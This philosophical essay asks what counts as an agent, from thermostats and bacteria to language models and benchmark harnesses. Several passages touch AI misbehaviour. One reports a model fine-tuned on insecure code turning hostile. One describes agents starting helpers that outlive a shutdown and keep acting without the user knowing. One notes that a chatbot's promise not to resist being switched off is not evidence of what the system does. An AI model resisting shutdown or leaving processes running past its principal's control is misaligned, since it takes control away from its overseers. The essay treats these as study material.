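Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a machine's workings are consistent with its having beliefs and a goal, rather than comparing predictions. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) An *interpretation map* assigns a belief to each of the machine's internal states. The interpretation is consistent if, as the machine's state changes, the assigned belief always changes according to Bayes' rule, and if each output is the best action given the belief and the goal.

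One of their examples is a machine whose internal state is a number *m* between 0 and 1. If *m* is 0.5 and the machine receives input 1, its new state is:

$$\frac{9}{5} - \frac{72}{5 \times 0.5 + 60} = 0.648$$

Nothing in this arithmetic mentions beliefs. But suppose we interpret *m* as the probability that some hidden object is in condition A. According to the interpretation, the action that the machine takes at 0.5 leaves a 45% chance of condition A, and input 1 has a probability of 90% in condition A and 40% otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives:

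$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.9}{0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.55 \times 0.4} = 0.648$$

The numbers match for other states and inputs too. The machine's outputs are also the best for a certain set of rewards, although it never receives any. Biehl and Virgo call the machine together with this interpretation an agent. The beliefs must be consistent, but they needn't be true, and the hidden object needn't exist.

They don't consider how the machine was created, and they note that this distinguishes their definition from the one in *Discovering Agents*. Although their method looks at internal states, it doesn't seem to exclude lookup tables like Block's machine. A device with a table has to keep a record of its inputs to find the right row, and we can pair each record with the belief that a perfect reasoner would have formed from those inputs. Every new input then changes the belief correctly. If the builders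 filled the table with the best actions, the outputs are right as well.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) interprets only a system's outward behaviour, so it can't distinguish a lookup table from a program that behaves identically. Anyone who agrees with Block that the difference matters needs a further condition about how a machine arrives at its outputs.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) applies interpretations to systems that keep something within limits. An observer picks a "good set" of states, such as those in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The thermostat is a good regulator if the good set contains some collection of states that the thermostat and the room never leave once they are in it. With a normal heater, 19 leads to 20 and 20 leads back to 19, so the thermostat is a good regulator. With the rewired heater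 on a hot day, the thermostat turns the heater on at 19 and the room drops to 18. From 20 upwards it leaves the heater off, and the room eventually passes 25. The room leaves the good range from every starting temperature, so the thermostat is no longer a good regulator.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its inputs. These beliefs may be trivial. The definition is also nearly symmetrical between the two halves of the system, so one could just as well say that the room regulates the thermostat. The observer decides to treat the thermostat as the agent and give it a goal.

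But observers can't describe a system however they like. However they describe the rewired heater, it won't keep the room between 19 and 25. Virgo and colleagues say that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are a real property of the system. Still, according to *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), a system can have more than one consistent interpretation, and its dynamics alone don't determine which is correct.

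### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel and colleagues generalise this dependence on an observer. They start from an account of agency, developed partly for living things, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that we can't tell whether a system meets any of these conditions without first making some choice, and they call a set of such choices a reference frame.

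The boundary between a system and its surroundings can be drawn in different places. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick that could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include, as with the thermometer and its blueprint. Goals are even easier to attribute. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The same problem arises mathematically, since a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour.

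Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, which seems too strong. Assuming that a chess program wants to win lets us predict a good deal about its moves, while assuming that a rock wants to convince us it is a rock doesn't help us predict where it will roll. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one possible way to choose between frames, although they leave open which principles are defensible.

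The comparison with physics is also incomplete. If two observers disagree about a train's speed, each can work out what the other will measure, because physics has rules for converting between their frames. Nobody has yet given such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of a reference frame to further research.

Even if agency is relative to a frame, that doesn't support calling an unused policy an agent. We can draw the boundary around the chip, the thermostat or the whole house, and in each case something inside the boundary affects something outside it. Changing the frame can change whether we credit an action to the thermostat or to its designers, but if no machine is running the policy, there is no action to credit.

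## Do the sensors and actuators have to be physical?

A thermostat has a thermometer and a heater switch, whereas a program that plays a video game only exchanges numbers with another program. Max H accepts both kinds of connection, but many definitions of an agent are stricter. From the weakest requirement to the strongest, they ask for:

- any input and output at all
- a closed loop, in which outputs affect later inputs
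- a body in the physical world
- a body that the system must itself maintain

Four examples show which kinds of systems meet each requirement: a program that moves a character through a simulated maze, a robot that sweeps a warehouse floor, a chatbot that only receives and sends text, and a bacterium.

| Requirement | Maze program | Robot | Chatbot | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any input and output | yes | yes | yes | yes |
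| Closed loop | yes | yes | yes, if somebody replies | yes |
| Physical body | no | yes | no | yes |
| Body that it maintains itself | no | no | no | yes |

### From any input to a closed loop

The least demanding definition comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook, as quoted in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009). Under this definition, something is an agent if we can regard it as sensing its surroundings and affecting them. All four systems qualify, and so does a weather station that measures the wind and emails a forecast every hour.

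The weather station has no closed loop, because its forecasts don't change the wind it measures. Franklin and Graesser's 1996 definition requires an autonomous agent to pursue its own agenda and to act "so as to effect what it senses in the future". The maze program meets the part about sensing, because if it outputs "left", the next position it receives is one square further left. The chatbot meets it too as long as the user replies, since what she types next depends on what the chatbot wrote. If she reads one reply and closes the window, the chatbot has affected her but not its later input from her.

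Requiring a loop excludes very little, though. Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues (1999), in *On Bots and Bacteria*, call a system embodied in an environment if each can perturb the other. A stone in a stream meets this definition, since the water wears down the stone and the stone diverts the water. Quick and colleagues accept that a system can be embodied without doing anything interesting.

Their definition deliberately leaves open what the system and its environment consist of. To explore the definition, they began writing Phenomorph, a program that imitates the bacterium *E. coli*'s relation to its surroundings, with web pages as the surroundings. *E. coli* alternates between swimming smoothly and tumbling into a random new direction. It tumbles less when it meets nutrients, so it tends to drift towards more of them. Phenomorph follows links instead of swimming, and its nutrients are keywords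 chosen by the user. When the paper came out, the program responded to keywords but couldn't yet home in on them.

Phenomorph may not meet its designers' own definition. Following a link changes which page the program reads next but hardly changes the web, whereas *E. coli* uses up the nutrients it finds. The maze program more plausibly meets the definition, because its character's position is part of the maze's state.

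### What does a simulated agent act on?

The argument for accepting simulated sensors and actuators is that a simulator runs on hardware. If the maze character is in column 3 and the program outputs "left", the simulator replaces the 3 in a memory cell with a 2. This changes the electrical charge in a chip, and the simulator later reads that cell to work out the program's next input. These events have times and effects, which the argument against calling a function an agent required of actions. The maze program's command is as physical as a robot's, although the robot's travels further, along a wire to a motor.

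It is less obvious what the maze program acts on. It could be the maze, the computer's memory, or nothing until somebody reads the result.

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs", Searle points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us wet. Similarly, no real door opens when the maze character opens a simulated one. Perhaps simulated actions aren't actions, just as simulated rain isn't rain, and the character does nothing.

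A common reply is that some simulated activities are the real thing. If a program simulates a pocket calculator and gets 7336 for 6288 + 1048, it has added the numbers. If two chess programs play each other, one of them can really win, even though there are no wooden pieces. Unlike rain, which has to be water, addition and chess can be done in almost any material.

Whether the sensors and actuators have to be physical depends on the action. Opening a door requires a physical door, and the maze program has never opened one. But the program does select outputs that change its next input, which doesn't require any particular material and is enough to make it an agent in the minimal sense.

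Searle might reject the example of the calculator, because he thinks a computer adds only relative to its users. But the maze program's effects don't depend on users in this way. Suppose a programmer leaves it to learn overnight. By morning, before anyone has read the results, it has played a million games that nobody watched, and its weights have changed. If it had gone right where it went left, it would have received different inputs and ended up with different weights.

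A move in a simulated maze can be described as a change in the maze or as a change in the computer's memory. Similarly, when a chess player moves her knight, she also moves a piece of wood, and these are two descriptions of one event. "The character moved left" and "the 3 became a 2" also describe one event, the first by the rules of the simulator and the second by what happened in the chip.

Anyone who accepts simulated sensors and actuators should also accept simulators that aren't computers. A clerk who works out in pencil what a thermostat and its room would do is simulating an environment. Each thermostat output she writes down helps determine the next temperature reading, so her calculation is a running system with a simulated sensor and actuator for as long as she keeps going.

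### Does an agent need a body?

Some roboticists build a body into the definition. LaValle, Center and colleagues (2023), in *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering*, say that an agent "has a physical body" and interacts with its environment through sensing and actuation. They then describe the interaction at each stage *k* with four equations:

$$y_k = h(x_k), \quad \iota_k = \phi_\pi(\iota_{k-1}, y_k), \quad u_k = \pi(\iota_k), \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$$

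The sensor *h* turns the external state *x* into an observation *y*. The agent uses *y* to update its internal state ι, and the policy π picks an action *u* based on that internal state. The action and the old external state determine the next external state.

These equations don't require a body. LaValle and colleagues' first example is Intbot, whose external state is an integer. Its policy subtracts 1 from a positive number, adds 1 to a negative number, and leaves 0 alone. If it starts at 3, it moves to 2, 1 and then 0, where it stays. The equations would be the same for a robot rolling along a track and for a counter in a computer's memory. LaValle and colleagues have good reason to concentrate on bodies, since they study how to create illusions for people, animals and robots, but their focus is no reason to think that acting requires a body.

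The maze program runs on a physical computer, but it doesn't sense or move the computer's case, so the case isn't part of its body in the way that a robot's arm is part of the robot's.

Suppose an engineer points a camera at the screen and builds a motorised finger to press the keys. The maze program now has a physical sensor and a physical actuator, but it makes the same moves as before. If an agent needs a body, adding the camera and the finger could turn a system that wasn't an agent into one that is. That seems implausible, because the finger only delivers the same commands by a longer route.

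Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis from Amsterdam, argues that agency requires a sense of embodiment, because agents must be able to sense and manipulate the world they inhabit. This embodiment apparently need not be physical, since Miller also accepts that some AI models are low-level agents and that something can be an agent in the world of a simple game. Such an agent has only limited agency because its world is limited.

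Miller suggests that a constant body may also make it easier to adapt. In the video game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at targets. When researchers moved the paddle higher up the screen, a trained model struggled, while people adjusted quickly. Miller points out that the people were still using familiar hand and eye movements. For the model, the change was more like having to control one's own hand from a metre away. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, having a body can improve an agent.

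Engineers' vocabulary also fits this view. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes conventional digital AI from systems that act on the physical world through continuous feedback. It has a chapter on "physical agents", and the adjective would hardly be needed if all agents were physical.

### How embodied is a robot?

Embodiment can come in degrees even if having a body doesn't. Quick and colleagues suggest measuring it by the complexity of the interaction between a system and its environment, which depends partly on how much each can transmit to the other. By that measure, a robot with two cameras and ten joints is probably more embodied than a thermostat.

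*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani et al., 2025) defines an agent as anything that registers observations through sensors, maps them to actions with a policy, and carries out those actions with actuators, whether its environment is physical or virtual. It calls an agent embodied if its sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment's state. Events in the environment can then change how the agent senses, decides and moves, as well as what it observes.

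Different environments can change more or less of the agent, as some variants of the maze program show:

| System | What events in its environment can change |
|---|---|
| Maze program with a frozen policy and no memory | only its observations |
| Maze program that learns from rewards | also its policy |
| Learning program whose character must eat to keep its eyesight | also its sensors |
| Learning program whose character must eat and can lose a leg | also its actuators |
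| Sweeping robot | any part that water, heat or a collision can reach |
| Bacterium | every part, including those that make and repair the others |

Christov-Moore and colleagues therefore treat ordinary simulated learners as somewhat embodied and living organisms as the most embodied. An ordinary simulator protects most of the agent from its environment. However badly the maze program plays, no wall or monster can rewrite its learning algorithm or remove its ability to output "left".

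The answer also depends on which environment we mean. The maze can't damage the program's code, but coffee spilled on the computer can. If we mean the room, the environment includes all of the program's hardware, but the program can't detect the coffee or move the cup. The robot is different because the floor it senses and sweeps can also break it, so avoiding damage can be part of its task.

Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an embodied agent can be *mortal*, meaning that it can reach a state it can do nothing to escape. When a character dies in a training simulation, the simulator usually starts another episode. They argue that the need to avoid such states could lead agents to build more general models of the world, and even to care about other agents whose survival helps their own. They propose exploring this in reinforcement learning. Their definition of an agent doesn't require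 embodiment, so the proposal is about what embodiment adds to an agent.

### Systems that maintain themselves

Barandiaran and colleagues don't think that a body is enough. They argue that a genuine agent must meet three conditions:

- **Individuality:** it distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the boundary.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it actively changes how it interacts with its surroundings.
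- **Normativity:** it regulates the interaction by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A gas in a container lacks individuality because only the container holds it together. A person with Parkinson's disease produces her own tremors, but they don't follow any norm of hers, so they aren't her actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's need for warmth sets the norm, but the cat performs the action. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

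The second condition is the hardest to pin down. An agent can't simply be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can it be whatever dominates the interaction, because someone who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as someone who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues' solution is:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S, E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S, E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

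*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat system and environment alike. The last one breaks the symmetry because, for some period *T*, the system changes one of the conditions, *p*. The diver's muscles briefly change her situation from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides which things count as conditions and which as ordinary variables.

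They describe how a system made up of a network of processes could meet all three conditions. Each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The system is an agent if it also adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going. In a bacterium, chemical reactions build the membrane, the membrane keeps the chemicals together, and swimming towards food brings in what the reactions need.

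This explains how *E. coli* differs from Phenomorph. If the bacterium never finds food, its reactions stop and it falls apart, whereas nothing happens to Phenomorph if it never finds a keyword. The sweeping robot also differs from the bacterium, even though it can drive to its charger when its battery is low. Its wheels and casing stay intact without battery power and could last for years in a cupboard. People also chose a clean floor as its measure of success.

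Barandiaran and colleagues use a regress to argue for individuality. If an observer has to decide where an agent ends, the observer must be an agent too, and someone else would have to decide where the observer ends. This resembles the regress that arises if running a policy requires a user, and it can be answered in the same way, because a robot's motor turns its wheel whether or not anyone has decided that both belong to the robot.

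Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses similar ideas to argue that no present-day program is a proper agent. Living things continually make their own parts, which gives them a goal nobody assigned them, to keep existing. A program's goals, data and computing environment all come from people. Jaeger concludes that a program either acts on behalf of an agent or doesn't act at all.

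Jaeger argues that putting a program in a robot doesn't make the program an agent, because computers keep software and hardware apart. Engineers can copy the robot's program to another robot without changing the first robot's wheels. But in a cell, the enzymes that read the genes are products of those genes, so the cell has no separate program to copy.

Jaeger concedes that self-producing patterns can exist in simulations such as cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. But he doubts that a simulation could capture everything an organism can do. Searle's storm example is a stronger objection here than it was for the maze program, because a simulated metabolism builds no proteins. If agency requires making one's own physical parts, a simulated bacterium isn't an agent.

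Barandiaran and colleagues think that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that habits or patterns of brain activity might also form networks that sustain themselves. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the group's three conditions don't mention being alive, and uses this approach to defend the agency of systems that combine people and machines. A self-sustaining pattern in a simulator might then qualify as an agent without having a physical body.

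The strict view of unused policies matches that of Max H. Barandiaran and colleagues, who call a frozen snapshot of an agent "a picture of a dead organization" because an agent exists only while its processes are going on.

### Is self-maintenance part of agency itself?

The strict conditions can be understood either as requirements for acting at all or as a description of a richer kind of agency that organisms have and robots lack.

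Jaeger's argument from outside goals doesn't show that robots can't act. A solicitor who sells a house for a client is acting, and lawyers call her the client's agent because she acts on someone else's behalf. Jaeger could reply that the solicitor already had goals of her own, but having them doesn't change what happens when she signs the contract. It is also unclear why goals have to start inside a system to belong to it. Natural selection shaped the way bacteria swim towards food, so that goal didn't start inside the bacteria.

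Actions don't always help to maintain the agent that performs them. A prisoner on hunger strike acts deliberately while her body wastes away. Defenders of the strict conditions could say that she is maintaining her commitments or her political identity, and Barandiaran and colleagues do allow for norms that go beyond survival. But if self-maintenance includes sustaining a pattern of behaviour, a robot whose learned habits reinforce themselves is harder to exclude as an agent.

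Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands (2025) argue in *Strange (mental) machines* that when an organism adjusts its behaviour to stay alive, it must do so through reliable mechanisms, which can be described as relations between inputs and outputs. If the organism has to evaluate its own state first, the evaluation needs a mechanism too. If that mechanism also needs evaluating, the chain of evaluations never ends, but if it can work without being evaluated, it isn't clear what the organism has that a machine must lack. Some theorists in the same tradition even regard the apparent purposes of simple organisms as an illusion. It is therefore risky to base the definition of agency on the bacterium.

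Still, the strict conditions identify a real difference. Things can go well or badly for a bacterium by a standard that comes from how it works, while the robot's standard for a clean floor comes from its owner. The bacterium's blind mechanism keeps itself in existence, unlike the robot's.

This seems to be only one kind of agency. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Agency* describes an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act, and treats the link with intentions as part of a more specific conception. Barandiaran and colleagues call their concept "minimal agency" and don't expect it to fit every legitimate use of the word, although they also present their conditions as necessary for being a genuine agent. Jaeger's term is "natural agency". Barandiaran's later *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, which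 are simple precursors of living cells, up to human autonomy. If agency can be that much richer than a protocell's, there may also be a more basic kind.

The thinner kind is enough for many purposes. A worker who sees the sweeping robot heading for her foot needs to know what the robot senses and how it will respond, but she doesn't need to know whether it builds its own wheels. The richer kind matters more if we ask whether switching the robot off would be bad for it.

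## What is the agent when the policy is a language model?

A language model is harder to count than a sweeping robot, which is one machine running one policy in one place. A thousand people may use the same model at once, and a single conversation may move between computers in different cities.

Suppose a thousand people each have one conversation with a model, which writes ten replies of 200 tokens in each. Every token takes one *forward pass*, in which the network's layers process the input once and produce scores for the next token. The replies therefore take 1,000 × 10 × 200 = 2 million forward passes. Someone who says "the AI is an agent" could mean any of the following:

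| Candidate | What kind of thing it is | How many there are | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | an encoding | one set, in as many copies as people make | deleting every copy |
| The weights with a sampling procedure | a function, once the code is fixed too | one | nothing, though people can stop using it |
| One forward pass | a very short run | 2 million | producing the scores |
| One conversation | a running system with pauses | 1,000 | unclear, perhaps losing the transcript |
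| The model with its tools, memory and control loop | a running system | one or many, depending on what the users share | stopping the loop, and perhaps erasing the memory |
| The character in the text | something the text portrays | one or 1,000, depending on how we count characters | a change of role |

*This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI's character, describes a similar list from other researchers, who tested whether models can adopt different ideas of what they are and whether this affects their behaviour. That list also includes a "collective", presumably all the instances together, and a "lineage", presumably a series of related models.

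If only a running system can be an agent, the first two rows drop out. That still leaves several candidates.

### Is it the conversation?

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) that we talk to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of a conversation. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had the belief, whether or not it really does. This standard is easy to meet. Congdon, in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), quotes Chalmers's example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

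*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises why Chalmers rejects the other candidates. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function that needn't exist anywhere in the world, which is close to Max H's objection to calling a policy an agent. The model also stays the same during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. He rejects the hardware because one step of a conversation may run in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, while each processor handles many other conversations.

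That leaves the *virtual instance*, the model running one conversation on whatever hardware is available. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an Amazon shopping cart. Machines around the world implement the cart, but a shopper who adds a book today can still find it there tomorrow.

Because companies sometimes switch models in the middle of a conversation, Chalmers also defines a *thread*, a series of instances in which each receives the previous one's conversation history as its context. Congdon says that a conversation that passes from a fast model to a slower one contains two threads. But by the definition he quotes, it contains one, because the second model receives the first one's history.

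Threads can also fork when a user goes back to an earlier message and asks for a different reply. The two continuations share a history, but they can't both be identical to the original thread, since their later messages may differ. So even counting one agent per conversation doesn't always give a definite number.

### Or only a single forward pass?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a conversation is too loosely connected to contain a lasting individual. As Beckmann and Butlin report his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step to the next. He calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion. Congdon also thinks that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens.

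Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than text passes from one token to the next. As a network processes a token, it stores vectors (lists of numbers) that later forward passes can retrieve. When Meta's Llama 3 70B processes token 101, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 sets of stored vectors × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

Some of this information seems to work like an intention. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They found that a feature for "rabbit", a pattern in the network's internal activity, was active before the first word of the second line. Later passes retrieved that information, which steered them towards the rhyme.

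A forward pass receives an input and affects what comes next, so it might be an agent in the minimal sense. But no single pass writes a line that ends in "rabbit", or even picks a token, since the sampling procedure picks the token afterwards. To explain the rhyme, we need the sequence of passes.

Beckmann and Butlin also use the rabbit example to argue for virtual instances over threads. Suppose a company switches models after the words "His hunger". The new model can't use the old one's stored vectors, so it must process the transcript from the beginning to compute its own. It may then work toward a different ending, such as "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation contains two minds in succession, if it contains any.

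When the same model moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the vectors from the transcript too. But the same weights applied to the same text produce almost the same vectors, so the plan to write "rabbit" comes back. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether the same instance resumes or a second one begins by reconstructing the first one's past.

This makes a conversation unusually easy to suspend. An ordinary program's memory must be restored before it can resume, but a printed transcript is nearly enough to resume a conversation, as long as somebody still has the weights and the code. Ten years later, someone could type in the transcript and get the next line of the poem.

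Congdon's best argument for agents that last for only one token is a conversation in which two models take turns, one token each. He expects the text to be coherent and infers that we can't identify a single model behind it. This is right, but it doesn't show that agents last for only one token. Two people can write a story by adding alternate words, and the story may make sense although it has no single author. Each person still remembers the whole story and may have a plan for it. Similarly, each model could keep its own stored vectors for the whole text.

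He also mentions *mixture-of-experts* models, which send different tokens through different subsets of the weights. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the attention layers, which retrieve information about earlier tokens, are the same for every token. The links across the conversation therefore remain.

### Is it the character?

People who talk to a chatbot usually think they are talking to somebody in particular, such as a patient, well-read assistant. *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes this character from the model. A model trained only to predict text can continue a doctor's notes, a Shakespearean villain's speech or a conspiracy theorist's rant. On janus's account, the model is a simulator that can produce many characters, including the doctor and the villain.

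Readers of a model's output can easily confuse the two. John Wentworth's *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* (2023) discusses one form of this confusion, mistaking text about an agent for an agent. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot whether it would let an engineer switch it off, and it replies, "Of course, I'd never resist." She learns from the reply what the assistant in the text would do, but not whether the system would leave its off switch alone. She can't find that out using a system that has no access to the switch.

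But the difference between the character and the system can be very small. If a model writes a story in which Anna emails her boss, no email is sent. Now suppose a program carries out any command in the model's output that follows a certain format. If the model, playing a helpful assistant, writes a command to email the boss, the boss gets an email. The model may have computed both texts in much the same way, but only the second is connected to a program that acts on it. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, also distinguishes models from "the systems in which they are embedded", and warns that fluent language makes those systems look more human than they are.

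Recent research suggests that some characters are more stable than janus's picture implies. Further training makes a helpful assistant the model's default character, and narrow training can replace it with a nasty one. In a study that Beckmann and Butlin describe, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 50% of a set of questions, many of them unrelated to programming. A control model trained on secure code gave none.

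The character a model plays also affects the activity inside its network. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, such as analyst, ghost and bohemian, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. In Google's Gemma 2 27B, 4 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, although the activity has over 4,000 dimensions. In the other two models, it took 8 and 19 directions to account for the same share.

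Beckmann and Butlin take these results as support for two further candidates. The *instance-persona* is a stretch of one conversation during which the model keeps the same character. The *model-persona* is that character across all the model's conversations. If a thousand users each talked to the helpful assistant, there would be a thousand instance-personas but only one model-persona.

*This Is So Claude!* contains a good objection to both. Even if researchers can turn a model's flattery up or down by changing its activity in one direction, they may not have found the boundaries of a mind. Adrenaline also changes how a person behaves, but nobody thinks it marks the boundaries of the person.

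The model-persona has another problem as a candidate for the agent. Like the two warehouse robots that share a policy, the assistants in two conversations can have different information, such as whether the user is allergic to nuts. A character that many conversations share is more like a temperament than an individual, and a temperament can explain why an agent wrote a rude email, but it is not the agent that sent it.

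Characters can also change abruptly. Congdon points out that a single prompt can turn the assistant into a villain with the opposite quasi-beliefs, and asks whether the user is then talking to someone else. In one sense the user is, as when an actor changes roles. But if the assistant sends one email and the villain another, the same running system sent both, and an engineer who wants to prevent a third has to stop that system or cut off its email access.

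### The model with its tools and memory

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies "agent" only to a larger system. He describes an agent by four components:

$$(G, \Pi, M, E)$$

The goal *G* may be vague or change over time. The *policy generator* Π determines what to do from the goal, observations, memory and available tools. The memory *M* lasts from one interaction to the next, and *E* is the set of possible actions and observations. A language model that keeps nothing between requests is not an agent by this definition, because it has no memory and pursues no goal across interactions.

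Foster distinguishes agents from ordinary software by writing that "a process has a program; an agent has a policy generator." One of his examples of ordinary software is a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a desired state. A developer has decided in advance how it will respond to each kind of discrepancy. A language-model agent told to find out why a website is slow may read the logs, form a theory, write a test and then revise the theory, although no developer wrote down that sequence.

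It is less clear that the agent generates a *new* policy. Foster grants that the model is "a fixed parameterized function" while it is in use. As with the thermostat that has a memory, if the policy's input is the whole history, including the instruction and everything the tools have returned, a single policy covers every possible instruction, and it was already fixed when the user typed hers.

Foster's distinction is still useful to engineers. They can read a Kubernetes operator's rules before they install it, but nobody can read a language model's responses to every possible history, so they have to test the model and hope the tests are representative. Foster treats the difference as a matter of degree, with fixed procedures at one end and open-ended policy generators at the other.

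His slogan also makes the generator something an agent *has*. So although his definition is much stricter than Max H's minimal requirement, the agent is the larger system under both.

It can be hard to say when such a system ends. Foster notes that an agent may wait for its next opportunity without using a processor and may start other agents that outlive it. Stopping an agent can also destroy what it has learned. Suppose an agent looking for cheap flights starts five helpers and then crashes. The helpers may keep searching, and perhaps booking, for a user who thinks she has switched the whole system off.

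Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, favour relying less on the concept of an agent. They reserve full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves, currently only organisms, and call language-model agents an "agentic facade". They argue that these systems just perform arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and that words like "belief" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics and may push researchers towards building systems that imitate people. They suggest studying world models, the dynamics of whole systems, and materials that compute.

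Gardner and Baulin are right that "planning" adds no term to any equation, but the word can help researchers decide what to look for. Someone who suspects that a model plans its rhymes will check for the rhyming word before the line begins. A complete list of the model's multiplications would contain the same information but would give no one a reason to look there. Gardner and Baulin also say that one could treat a language model as a component in a larger computational system, and someone who thinks only the larger system acts can agree.

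### What does a test of a model measure?

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one *harness* and 99.9% with another. A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of relying on the model's visible notes.

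| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous figures come from different effort settings. With both harnesses set to high effort, the gap is wider, at 54.8% against 99.9% for the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast on the combinations of game and effort setting that both harnesses solved.

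A little notation shows how this can happen without any change to the weights. Let *f* be the function from the model's context to its next output. The harness turns the history of a game, *h*, into a context, *c*(*h*). The policy that plays the game is then:

$$\pi(h) = f(c(h))$$

Two harnesses give two versions of *c*, and therefore two policies, even though *f* is the same. If a harness throws away part of the history, the policy gives the same probabilities for any two histories that differ only in that part. Suppose a player works out on move 3 that blue tiles are deadly. If neither the move nor the reasoning is still in the context at move 90, the policy gives the same probabilities as if the player had never found out.

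OpenAI had found something like this in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in reporting a higher score, and it recommends its own software for achieving it. But ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with this finding.

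The harness doesn't account for all of Astra's score. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar features in OpenAI's July test and scored only 38.3%, far below Astra, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of games. The model still has to work things out before a good harness can help it use them.

The two kinds of result are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the second figure came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

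ARC Prize says that one harness shows how models compare under the same conditions and the other shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. It now reports both scores, and neither is the model's "real" score. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run its own code, and ARC Prize says those results show "the combined performance of the model and its tools".

This matters for safety tests. At low effort, the same Astra weights score 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% in the other. So a poor result in a test of dangerous skills may show only that the testers' harness was poor, and somebody else may soon build a better one. Testers who want to know what people could do with a set of weights have to try hard to build good systems around them. Those who want to know what a particular product will do should test it with the tools, memory and permissions that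 its users will have.

### Can stored weights be dangerous?

A weights file on a disconnected disk does not book flights or break into computers. It can still be a serious hazard because of what somebody could do with it, much as a sealed vial of smallpox is a hazard even while it is infecting nobody.

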